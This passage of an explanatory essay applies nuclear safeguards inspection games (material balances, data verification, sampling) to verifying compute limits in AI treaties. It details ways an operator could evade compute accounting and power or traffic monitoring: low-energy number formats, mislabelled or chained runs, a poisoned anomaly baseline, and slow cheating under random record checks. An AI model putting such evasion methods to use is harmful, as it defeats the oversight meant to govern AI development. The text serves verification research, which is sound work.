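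Suppose the operator of a small plant wants to divert 8 kg of plutonium over a year. The measurement error has a standard deviation (σ) of 2 kg for each stocktaking and 1 kg for the flows in each half-year. A half-year balance includes two stocktakings and one set of flows, so its σ is √(4 + 1 + 4), or 3 kg. If the inspector adds the two balances together, the mid-year stock and its error cancel, because it is the closing stock of the first balance and the opening stock of the second. The σ for the whole year is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4), or 3.16 kg, only slightly more than for half a year.

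The inspector allows a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole year and considers three tests. The first uses only the balance for the full year. The second checks each half-year's balance separately, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each time. The third assumes that the operator will divert material early and uses the best test for that case, which gives the second half-year's balance 4/9 of the weight of the first.

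| Taken in each half-year | Year's balance only | Separate tests | Test weighted towards the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg, then 0 | 81% | 78% | 91% |
| 4 kg, then 4 kg | 81% | 50% | 69% |
| 0, then 8 kg | 81% | 78% | 37% |

The mid-year stocktaking provides information, since the weighted test detects an early theft better than the other tests do. But the operator can adapt to that test by waiting until July to steal, and only the test based on the whole year's balance guarantees an 81% chance of detection.

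No other test can guarantee a higher detection probability, because the operator can limit it to 81% by taking 4 kg in each half-year, even if the inspector knows this plan. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, identifies the most powerful test between two fully specified possibilities. For "nothing taken" and "4 kg taken twice", that test adds the two balances, and its detection probability is still 81%. Since the same test also assures the inspector of 81% whatever the operator's plan, neither side can improve its result by changing its own choice. Mathematicians call this a saddle point.

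Avenhaus proved the result in 1986 for any number of periods. If the operator takes a total of M and σ is the standard deviation of the year's balance, the guaranteed detection probability is Φ(M/σ − z), however the operator spreads the taking over the year. Material accountancy is one of the two practical models that Avenhaus and colleagues solve in their 2002 handbook chapter.

If the shared stocktakings are the only link between the balances, the operator's best plan is to divide the total it steals among the periods in proportion to how much each period's measurement errors contribute to the variance of the year's balance. The first period's contribution comes from the opening stocktaking and its flows, the last period's from the closing stocktaking and its flows, and every other period's from its flows alone.

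*On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981) treats the same question for space as well as time. A plant can keep separate books for, say, the area where it dissolves fuel and the area where it purifies plutonium. One area ships material to the next, and if both record the same measurement of it, that measurement cancels when the inspector adds the balances. The saddle-point argument then applies to areas as it does to periods. Unlike the total, separate books can still show where a loss occurred.

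### Early detection

Avenhaus and Zamir's result assumes that detection is equally useful whenever it comes. But inspectors also want to detect a diversion early, and in this game early detection conflicts with a high probability of detection. An inspector who waits for the year's balance may learn in December that plutonium went missing in January, long after a state could have turned it into weapon parts. In the example, separate tests detect an early theft of 8 kg by mid-year 76% of the time, but they give a much weaker guarantee against a theft in two halves.

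Avenhaus and Zamir studied this conflict in a two-period game. The inspector suffers an extra loss of d times the share of the material that the operator takes in the first period. After the first balance, the inspector can raise an alarm and the operator can give up its plan. The more material the first balance shows as missing, the less the second needs to show to trigger an alarm. In the cases below, each balance has an error as large as the amount the operator wants to take, and the operator loses twice as much from an alarm as it gains from a successful diversion.

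| Extra loss from early diversion (d) | First balance that triggers an alarm | Share taken in first period | False alarms | Missed diversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3σ | 50% | 8.0% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 2.3σ | 44% | 8.5% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 1.7σ | 32% | 10.6% | 60% |

If early detection has no value, the inspector does not test the first balance. As its value rises, the inspector lowers the first threshold, and the operator moves more of the theft into the second period. The share of diversions that the inspector misses hardly changes, but less material disappears early and the rate of false alarms rises somewhat. In the calculated equilibrium, the operator never used its option to give up. The game was solved numerically and only for two periods, so a plant with monthly balances may behave differently.

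### Near-real-time accountancy

Near-real-time accountancy means closing balances every few days or weeks, mostly by estimating what is in the tanks while the plant runs. A week's throughput is small, and so is the error in measuring it. At 7,500 kg a year, the weekly throughput is 144 kg, and a 1% error is 1.4 kg.

Suppose these weekly errors are independent and the error in the stock is negligible. The inspector again accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, so each of the 52 weekly tests may have a false alarm probability of only 0.1%. The detection probabilities for 8 kg are then:

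| How the operator takes 8 kg | 52 weekly tests | One test on the year's balance |
|---|---|---|
| All in one week | 99% | 19% |
| Evenly over the year | 7% | 19% |

Weekly tests work very well against a sudden theft but are almost useless against a slow one. The 19% is higher than the earlier 6.2% because independent errors partly cancel over the year, so σ is about 10 kg instead of 75 kg. Miller's calculation in effect treats the 1% as a systematic error, like that of a wrongly calibrated tank, which never cancels because it has the same sign every week. If the errors were independent, a theft of 34 kg a year could be detected with 95% probability, instead of 246 kg. Calibration therefore matters at least as much as how often balances are taken.

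Sequential tests are meant to detect both a single large theft and a series of small ones. In Page's test, named after the statistician E. S. Page, the inspector adds each week's MUF to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. With an allowance of 1 kg, weekly MUFs of 3, 0, 2 and 4 kg give running totals of 2, 1, 2 and 5 kg. The total would cross an alarm threshold of 4 kg in the fourth week, although no single MUF exceeded it. A large theft crosses the threshold at once, and a series of small ones may cross it later. The saddle-point result still holds, so no sequential test with the same yearly false alarm rate can guarantee a higher detection probability by the end of the year than the closing balance does.

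Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that researchers studied the method at Tokai from 1978 but that the plant adopted it only in 1991. One problem was that the operator lacked the reliable figures for its own measurement errors that are needed to set z and σ. Another was that nobody can directly measure the plutonium in pipes, pumps and evaporators.

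A full stocktaking at a large plant, with the equipment emptied and cleaned, takes about a week, so it can't be done every week. Rokkasho's operator built scale models of an evaporator and of the columns that extract plutonium, to learn how to estimate their contents during operation. The plant's sampling system can't draw from many tanks at once, so inspectors planned to take fewer samples at each check. They would check the stock about every ten days, when most of the plutonium would be in tanks they could measure.

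The British plant Thorp is a warning about such systems. In 2001 its operator and the European inspectorate called near-real-time accountancy there "fully operational". A pipe then leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. Accountants spotted the discrepancy in March 2005, while several safety instruments were not working. Lyman takes the episode as evidence against the method. That is partly fair, but the broken pipe fed a tank in which the plant first measured its plutonium, so much of the loss probably occurred before the plutonium entered the accounts. The leak was also an accident, which nobody at Thorp was trying to hide.

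An alarm must also lead to an explanation to be useful. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, the MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed the powder was stuck inside its equipment, but its instrument for measuring such deposits had an error of about 15%, too large to rule out a diversion of 8 kg. The IAEA wanted the equipment cut open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The clean-up cost $100 million, and the operator could not report a MUF below 10 kg until November 1996.

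### When the operator falsifies the books

So far the operator has stolen plutonium but kept honest accounts. If it took 8 kg and also reported a closing stock 8 kg too high, the MUF would return to zero. Understated receipts or overstated shipments would have the same effect. The inspector therefore remeasures a sample of the items and compares the results with the reports. This data verification game is the other model solved in the handbook chapter.

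Inspectors usually summarise the comparison in a statistic called D, which is the average difference between the reported and remeasured values in the sample, multiplied by the number of items in the plant. D estimates the total falsification, and inspectors can use it to correct the reported MUF. The corrected figure is called MUF-D.

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each reported to contain 2 kg of plutonium, and the inspector remeasures 25 of them. To hide a loss of 8 kg, the operator can remove 80 g from every can or empty four cans. The inspector can test the D statistic with a 5% false alarm probability, or look for any single can that is more than 1 kg short.

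| Falsification | Inspector's test | Error of 0.05 kg per can | Error of 0.3 kg per can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 g from every can | D | Over 99% | 38% |
| 80 g from every can | Any can 1 kg short | 0% | 3% |
| Four empty cans | D | 71% | 40% |
| Four empty cans | Any can 1 kg short | 69% | 69% |

If the instrument is accurate, an operator diverting plutonium does best to empty a few cans and hope that the inspector picks others, as with the broken seals at the spent fuel stores. The operator can instead falsify all the cans slightly if the instrument is poor, because the discrepancies may be indistinguishable from measurement error.

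Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski (1991) proved in *Optimal Data Verification Tests* that D is the best statistic if the inspector remeasures everything or only one item, and for samples of any size if the total falsification is small. When the inspector remeasures two items out of three and the falsification is large, their numerical results indicate that another test is better. This may be because averaging dilutes one large discrepancy with many harmless differences, 24 of them in the example of the cans.

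Planners can also overrate D. *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic* explains that D's uncertainty comes from both the choice of items for the sample and the error in remeasuring them. An estimate that assumes honest reports includes only the instrument error. For the four empty cans and the accurate instrument, such an estimate would put the average shortfall at eight standard deviations, implying near-certain detection, but 31% of samples contain none of the empty cans. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987) warns more generally that detection probabilities calculated in this way "can be far too optimistic".

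All of this requires the operator to report before it knows what the inspector has measured. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that the IAEA normally withhold its measurements from both the operator and the state until the operator makes its declaration. This took some care at Rokkasho, because the inspectors share instruments, the sampling system and an on-site laboratory with others.

### Why the plant also has cameras

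Ehinger and Johnson write that the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards always knew the measurements could not reliably reveal the diversion of one significant quantity. The plant therefore has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Cameras above the storage ponds watch the spent fuel, and radiation detectors record it moving towards the cutting machines. Other instruments monitor tank levels so that inspectors can see whether liquid moves when and where the operator has declared. According to CNIC, Japan's government points to this kind of containment and surveillance when critics bring up the MUF.

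Inspectors spend a great deal of time reviewing the pictures from these systems. Most of the equipment was originally designed with little protection against tampering, so securing it later was expensive. The designers said the most important reason for the systems' success was the "open and full cooperation" of the operator and the state. Lyman objects that inspectors can't count on this in the countries that worry them most. He had also seen no report that the system met the IAEA's detection goals.

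Suppose the cameras and detectors would catch 90% of attempts to remove 8 kg, and the yearly balance independently detects 6.2%. Together they detect 90.6%, so the balance adds almost nothing against a theft of that size. It is useful because it covers every route out of the plant, including those that nobody thought to watch. If an operator took 250 kg through an unmonitored pipe, the yearly balance would detect the loss about 95% of the time, provided the inspectors had also checked the figures behind it.

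## Accounting for computation in a declared data center

A treaty that caps AI training could require data centers to account for their computation, much as a reprocessing plant accounts for its plutonium. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. The inspector estimates how much computation the chips at a declared site did, then checks whether the operator's declared work explains nearly all of it.

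Baker and colleagues would have the inspector establish that the operator did the work it declared, that this work was allowed, that the declared sites ran no other large jobs, and that nobody has a large hidden site. Compute accounting is meant to reveal undeclared jobs at declared sites, but finding hidden sites takes other methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, would let governments compare declared clusters with records of where chips were delivered.

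Computation suits this kind of accounting because advanced AI chips have few uses outside AI and large numbers of them take up a lot of space. Training datasets and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity has many other uses. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise argues that computation is easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

### The balance for one site

Unaccounted compute is the gap between the computation a site's chips could have done and the computation the operator has declared and supported with evidence:

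unaccounted compute = (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time) − declared and evidenced work.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) uses the same formula for capacity. It proposes that cloud companies calculate this figure for each customer and report it twice a year to American export control officials or accredited auditors.

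Suppose a site has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and they run at 40% utilisation. Thirty days have 2.59 million seconds, so the chips do

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 million ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

If the operator has evidence for 9.9 × 10^25 operations, about 5 × 10^24 are unaccounted for. As with missing plutonium, the gap could be a violation or an error in one of the figures. A 5% error in the capacity estimate is enough to hide this amount, which 5,000 of the chips perform in a month. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as the work of thousands of chips over several months, so a persistent 5% error could hide a large-scale violation at a site this big.

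Utilisation is the hardest figure to establish. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They suggest that the inspector assume a high but achievable value. If the inspector assumes 50% but an honest operator's chips ran at 40%, the operator has to explain 2.6 × 10^25 operations that never took place. If the inspector assumes 40% but the operator secretly reaches 45%, the operator can hide 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues would reduce the risk of overestimating by helping honest operators reach the assumed utilisation.

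### What inspectors can measure

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of many of the tools in November 2024 and estimated how long each would take to develop.

| What the inspector needs | Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Ownership registry and physical count | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips entering or leaving | Joint monitoring of the perimeter and gates | High | Under 2 years |
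| Power use or network traffic | External sensors | High | 1–2 years |
| Utilisation | Inference from chip activity or power | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Evidence for declared work | Re-running parts of it | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A place to re-run it | Data center that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

Counting chips is the easiest step. If 1,000 of the 100,000 declared chips are missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The check would not reveal undeclared chips, so inspectors also have to look around the building. To verify peak speed, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known ones or scanning their circuits, since a manufacturer might understate the speed to help its government.

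Power meters show when the chips are active. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power use of 10,000 H100 chips at about 10 megawatts, so the site in the example might draw 100 megawatts, with the hidden 5% using about five. That much power is easy to measure, but it is hard to work out how many operations it powered.

Network traffic provides a separate check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches this traffic. Baker and colleagues also consider devices that tap the connections between individual chips, which would reveal more but require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

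### From electricity to operations

The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the format and values of the numbers involved. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation on 16-bit numbers for Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. An operator can therefore run its declared work on numbers that need little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

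Kimpson and colleagues tried this with a run that completed the declared work and used the same total energy as an honest run, but also did hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's peak capacity. They then calculated an upper limit on what an operator could hide, and showed how it falls as the inspector learns or can assume more. The last two columns below apply their formula to the example, assuming its chips behave like the A100. Each row adds to what the inspector knew in the row above.

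| What the inspector knows or assumes | Limit at any utilisation, as a share of peak capacity | Limit at 40% utilisation, as a share of declared work | Hidden operations a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 116% | 279% | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Energy needed for the declared work, from re-running it | 34% | 75% | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work resembles the AI jobs tested | 7.1% | 15% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
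| Chips stay warm and loaded with data | 5.9% | 12% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Exact power use apart from computation | 3.0% | 4.7% | 4.8 × 10^24 |

(The first row can exceed 100% because hidden work on 8-bit numbers runs at twice the declared speed.)

Only the last row reaches the 5% error assumed in the example, so 5% is optimistic for an inspector who relies on power measurements. Even the second row requires knowing the chips' clock speed, which changes the energy per operation, and nobody has a deployable way to check that speed from outside. The first two rows exaggerate the danger, though, because they assume that the hidden operations use as little energy as multiplying by zero, and multiplying by zero would not train a model. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the limit to a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to spread the work over the chips.

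### Recognising the kind of work

An inspector can also look for the pattern of power use that training produces, instead of counting operations. Ansari points out that sustained high power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. But in a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle.

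Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm probability of 1%. The best disguise, drastically varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a day the software still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computation needed to get an equally good model by 93–267%.

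In these simulations, the forbidden run used 90% of the site's peak power, while the honest sites it was compared with used 5% for smaller training runs. A hidden run using 5% of the site might therefore blend in with permitted runs, so the method seems better suited to detecting a site that has switched largely to forbidden training than one that hides a small share.

A sensor on each chip could find smaller jobs. Since Ansari's review, several researchers have tested software that recognizes training on disguised work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that two earlier classifiers caught most disguised training, but only 43–48% in the worst case.

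Kimpson's own method does not need examples of training. The inspector records a chip's electric current while it does its declared work, and software then flags anything that looks different. On one chip, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary queries, usually within about three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day across 100,000 chips. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large hidden run would set off thousands together.

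The original recording is the weak point, because if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records, the software learns to accept training. When 18 five-second samples of training were added to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the software completely missed one kind of hidden run. It still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and is not treated as proof of a violation.

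### A year of small errors

A hidden 5% crosses the lower limits in current proposals quickly.

| Limit on one training run | Time needed by the whole site | Time needed by a hidden 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 7 hours | 6 days |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 2 months |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 19 months |
| 10^27 | 9½ months | 16 years |

An inspector would have to account for the site's computation to within about 1% to be sure that nobody exceeded the strictest draft's limit of 10^24 operations in a month. The United States for a time required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, which would take more than a year and a half to reach with a hidden 5% of the site's computation. Compute accounting at a site of this size is therefore more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one. An operator could reach a limit sooner by combining the hidden shares of several sites.

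As with plutonium, how much an operator can hide in a year depends on whether the errors are systematic or independent. A systematic 5% error grows to about 6 × 10^25 operations over 12 months, while independent monthly errors of the same size grow only with the square root of the number of months, to about 2 × 10^25. A wrong assumption about a chip's efficiency is likely to cause a systematic error, because the inspector repeats it every month.

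The test used for plutonium can be applied here, with the 5% as the standard deviation of the monthly balance and a 5% false alarm probability. If an operator hides 5 × 10^24 operations in one month, the test detects it 26% of the time. If the operator does so every month, a test of the year's total detects it 97% of the time when the errors are independent, but still only 26% of the time when the error is systematic.

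### No stock to measure

Compute accounting and material accounting both subtract one large figure from another, so a small percentage error can conceal a large amount. Operators can falsify either kind of account. But the comparison does not hold for the closing inventory.

If plutonium is stolen in March, inspectors can still detect the loss in December by having the plant emptied and measuring what is left. They can't detect a forbidden run this way, because a chip used for one looks the same afterwards as any other. Recounting the chips only shows that none are missing. The forbidden model may still exist, but the operator can move the file elsewhere.

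Errors also add up differently for computation because it has no stock to measure. At the small plutonium plant, extending the balance period from half a year to a year raised the standard deviation only from 3 to 3.16 kg, because the mid-year stocktaking error cancelled. Computation has no stocktaking error to cancel, so doubling the period raises the standard deviation by 41% if the errors are independent and by 100% if they are systematic.

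An alarm is also harder to resolve in a data center than in a nuclear plant, where equipment can be cut open and checked for powder stuck inside. For ambiguous findings about computation, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification, investigating the suspicious area more closely and, if necessary, demanding a temporary shutdown. A shutdown stops further violations, but explaining past ones requires records. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore relies on random checks of records that the operator can no longer change, with resource accounting as an additional safeguard.

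### What happens to the detection delay

Most inspection games end with a check that finds any violation with certainty, but a data center has no such check. At the spent fuel stores, the final check limited the expected delay with k visible visits to T/(1 + k(1 − β)), where β is the probability that a visit misses a violation.

Suppose instead that the year-end check is no better than the visits before it, and that the same cycle repeats every year. As at the fuel stores, the expected delay D equals the gap between checks plus βD, but now this also holds for the last gap of the year. With k + 1 equal gaps in the period,

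D = T / [(k + 1)(1 − β)].

For three visits and a year-end check, the two formulas give:

| Miss probability (β) | Expected delay if the year-end check is certain | Expected delay if it is no better than a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 20% | 3.5 months | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 4.8 months | 6.0 months |
| 90% | 9.2 months | 30.0 months |

Good checks make up for the loss of the final one, but with poor ones the delay can run well beyond the year.

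Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the violation. Suppose monthly balances each detect a hidden 5% with a probability of 26%. If the errors are independent, the average delay is 3.9 months. If the error is systematic, the inspector detects the violation after the first month with a probability of 26% and otherwise never does. Adding a year-end check that is certain to find the violation would make the average delay 9.1 months, but without one there is no finite average.

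(Monthly tests also have a price. With a false alarm probability of 5% each and independent errors, an honest operator would face at least one false alarm in 46% of years.)

The formula also assumes that the violation continues until someone finds it, but a training run ends. A hidden run of 10^25 operations takes about two months in the example. Two independent monthly balances have a 45% chance of detecting it, and balances taken after the run cannot detect it. The deadline game is therefore a better model than the games about average delay. Under its rule, a 45% chance of timely detection deters the operator if the penalty is at least 1.2 times the gain. With a systematic error, the chance falls to 26% and the penalty must be at least 2.9 times the gain.

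### Real work under a false label

Instead of leaving the forbidden work out of its declarations, the operator could declare it as something else. If it reports a forbidden training run as answers to customers' questions, with the right number of operations, its unaccounted compute is zero. The chips did the work and used the electricity, so neither the balance nor a simple power meter shows anything wrong. The inspector has to check what the work was, for example by re-running parts of it in a trusted data center.

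An operator might describe each job correctly but mislead the inspector about how the jobs are connected. Suppose an operator declares ten runs of 9 × 10^23 operations, each below a limit of 10^24. If each run continues from the model the previous one produced, they amount to a single run of 9 × 10^24 operations. Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring every run to start from random values that the inspector can reproduce.

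Declarations can also overstate the computation a job needed. During training, chips often repeat calculations because this is quicker than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who makes no allowance for the repeated work will suspect honest operators, but allowing for it lets an operator who avoided the repetition hide 5 × 10^24 other operations.

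Baker and colleagues list further ways to inflate a declaration. The operator could submit nearly the same job twice, declare code containing calculations that it never runs, or report answers from a large model that it could have predicted with less computation. Inspectors could look for duplicates and ask for intermediate results. Calculations that never run seem the hardest to detect.

An operator could also exploit differences between machines to hide computation. Suppose that, in the same time, one server can do either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while a second server can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could claim to run A on the first server and B on the second, but secretly do the reverse. The declaration would account for both machines' time even though they had done twice the declared computation. The claim would be suspicious mainly because nobody would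 assign the jobs so wastefully, and Baker and colleagues would require operators to declare an efficient arrangement.

### When the same hidden amount buys more

Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier over time, as companies make more chips, chips get faster, and algorithms need fewer operations. Suppose the computation needed for a given AI capability halves every year. After three years, 5 × 10^24 hidden operations would achieve what takes 4 × 10^25 today. To keep the same capability out of reach, a treaty would have to halve its limit every year, and the inspector would have to halve the amount of computation its errors can hide.

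This gives the operator a new reason to wait. Today, a hidden run of 10^25 operations takes two months and has a 45% chance of being detected if the monthly errors are independent. In a year, the same model will need only 5 × 10^24 operations, which take one month and lower the chance to 26%. A penalty twice the gain would therefore deter the run today but not next year. Waiting can benefit the operator even if the monitoring never stops, unlike in the earlier games, where the operator waited for the inspectors to leave. However, a model that would give its owner a lead today may be worth less in a year.

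Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent violations of a fixed size indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most capable systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip production and perhaps the large experiments that lead to better algorithms, but Baker and colleagues describe this as costly.

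## Continuous records checked by random sample

The inspector has to look at individual jobs to find a forbidden training run declared as something else, and a large site runs far too many jobs to check them all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. In several designs, the site therefore records everything, and the inspector later checks a tiny random share of the records.

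Checking a random sample works only if the operator cannot rewrite a record after learning that the inspector will look at it. To prevent this, the operator immediately sends the inspector a digital fingerprint of the record, called a commitment, and keeps the record. Changing one letter of the record changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same fingerprint. The mailbox at the fuel factories served the same purpose.

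A fingerprint also keeps the record secret, unless the inspector can guess what the record contains. If each record held a single word of an AI's answer, the inspector could fingerprint all 200,000 or so words and word fragments the model uses and look for a match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests putting at least ten words or fragments in each record.

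### Sampling the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips keep the records themselves. At random moments, about once every ten days, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip, copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and store a fingerprint of the copy. The operator would keep the copies and a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

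An inspector who picks a chip reads its fingerprints and asks for the training transcripts behind them. A computer cluster trusted by both sides then re-runs a few short stretches of the training and checks that they lead to the recorded model. Shavit wanted inspectors to examine the chips physically, because an operator with unlimited access could probably defeat a chip's security but would usually leave visible damage. Inspectors need only one chip from the forbidden run to detect it, whether that chip holds a genuine snapshot or shows signs of tampering.

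Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100 chips spreads a run of 10^25 operations over a year. At full speed this takes about 314 chips, or 0.3% of them. If the inspector samples 64 chips a month, the chance of finding one with a snapshot of the run is 17% in any month and 90% over the year. The operator could finish in a month with about 3,800 chips, but then that month's sample would have a 90% chance of including one of them. Shavit found that using fewer chips for longer hardly ever helps the operator. Even spreading the same run over 100 times as long reduces the detection probability by less than 5%.

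The number of chips to sample depends on the size of the run and the size of the stock. These are Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the end of a year-long run:

| Operations in the run | Chips to sample a year, out of 100,000 | Out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10^25 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated that 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10^25 operations. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate grows in proportion to the number of chips and their speed.

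A snapshot taken before the run passed the legal limit can't prove a violation, so the 90% figure applies only to runs of at least twice the limit. Verifying the transcript is a larger problem, because researchers had already forged transcripts that passed the closest existing test, and Shavit left a reliable test as an open problem. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might also lack the security features his scheme needs.

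### Committing first and checking later

MIRI's 2026 overview, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, proposes a method that does not rely on the chips. Cankaya thinks rival states will never be able to prove to each other that a complex chip has no hidden flaws. Devices called network taps would sit on the cables between the AI servers and the outside world, compute fingerprints of all the traffic, and send only the fingerprints to the inspector. A simple glass splitter would give the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator could check that nothing else gets out.

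The operator stores the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a site with 100,000 chips would need to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the site's cost.

The inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator brings the matching records into a sealed room, preferably in the same building, with no connection to any outside network. The room holds at least three small sets of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one from a third party. Each set confirms that the records match their fingerprints, reruns the computation and compares the result with the record. A fast AI chip that nobody trusts can do the heavy calculation, because it receives only the inputs and so can't copy the answer the operator claimed.

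A result leaves the room only if the sets of computers agree, and it normally contains only the fingerprints that passed. An operator that cannot produce a record fails the check. If the computers cannot reproduce a record, or the sets disagree, an investigation follows. Confidential data stays on site.

### How many records to check

If a fraction f of the records is false and a check exposes every false record it examines, n random checks find at least one with probability

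1 − (1 − f)^n.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record when 0.1% are false, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 records (n = ln 0.05/ln 0.999). The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks work as well for 17 billion records as for a million. The total mattered for the seals at the spent fuel stores because the inspector checked a large share of a small stock.

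The formula also implies that an inspector who finds no false record in n checks can be 95% confident that f is below about 3/n. MIRI applies this to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an operator prove it did a computation correctly without showing the data. A single chip took 803 seconds to produce one such proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. If 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips did nothing but produce proofs, they could prove about 11,000 answers a day, or one in 1.6 million. If no proof failed that day, the inspector could still be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the answers were false.

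### Cheating slowly

An operator who knows the formula will want to keep f low by spreading the violation over a longer period. Suppose that at the earlier site, with 100,000 chips performing 10^26 operations a month, every record covers the same amount of computation and the inspector checks ten random records a day. The operator wants to hide a run of 10^24 operations, which is the limit in the strictest draft treaty and 29% of the site's daily work.

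| Share of records that are false | Time to finish the run | Chance of detection before it finishes | Average delay if the violation continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 days | 94% | 10 days |
| 0.1% | 9½ months | 94% | 3.3 months |
| 0.01% | 8 years | 94% | 2.7 years |

The chance of detection stays the same because a run at a tenth of the pace takes ten times as long, so the inspector makes ten times as many checks. At any pace, the sample contains 2.9 false records on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−2.9), or 6%. However, the delay before detection is 1/(10f) days, so it grows as the operator cheats more slowly.

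Doubling the number of daily checks halves the delay. To keep the chance of detection at about 95% for a job a tenth as large, the inspector would need about 100 checks a day. Slow cheating might still work if better algorithms shrank the job faster than the inspector increased the number of checks.

Real records differ in size, so the operator could put the forbidden work into a few very large ones, much as the operator of a plutonium store might empty a few cans. The inspector should therefore select each record with probability proportional to the computation it covers.

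### When honest records fail the check

Re-running a computation can fail to reproduce the recorded result for innocent reasons, such as a faulty chip or a wrong software version in the log. Even a small false alarm probability matters when the inspector makes thousands of checks. If it makes 3,000 a month and 0.1% of an honest operator's records fail, it will get three false alarms a month on average, as many as the genuine alarms from an operator who falsifies 0.1% of its records.

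The inspector then cannot treat a single failure as proof and has to count failures. If it accepts at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest operator in any month, the results are:

| False alarm probability per record | False alarms a month | Failures needed for an accusation | Chance of detecting 0.1% false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 2 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 7 | 39% |
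| 1% | 30 | 40 | 13% |

With a false alarm probability of 0.1%, the inspector would need 10,000 checks a month to get back to 84%. Investigating each failure would probably take less work. A second run on different equipment would resolve many failures caused by random faults, but not those caused by a mistake in the operator's log.

One reader of MIRI's draft objected that a cheat could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms, which would teach the inspector to ignore alarms. The draft acknowledges the problem and asks both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a failure until they can attribute it to error or intent, but it does not describe a procedure. The problem is greatest where AI programs judge whether the work was permitted, because that judgment is less clear-cut than checking whether two numbers match.

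### No gaps, but still a delay

In most of the earlier games, the inspector gathers and examines evidence during the same visit, which leaves gaps in the evidence between visits. With committed records, the site gathers evidence continuously and the inspector can examine it at any time. MIRI sums up the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

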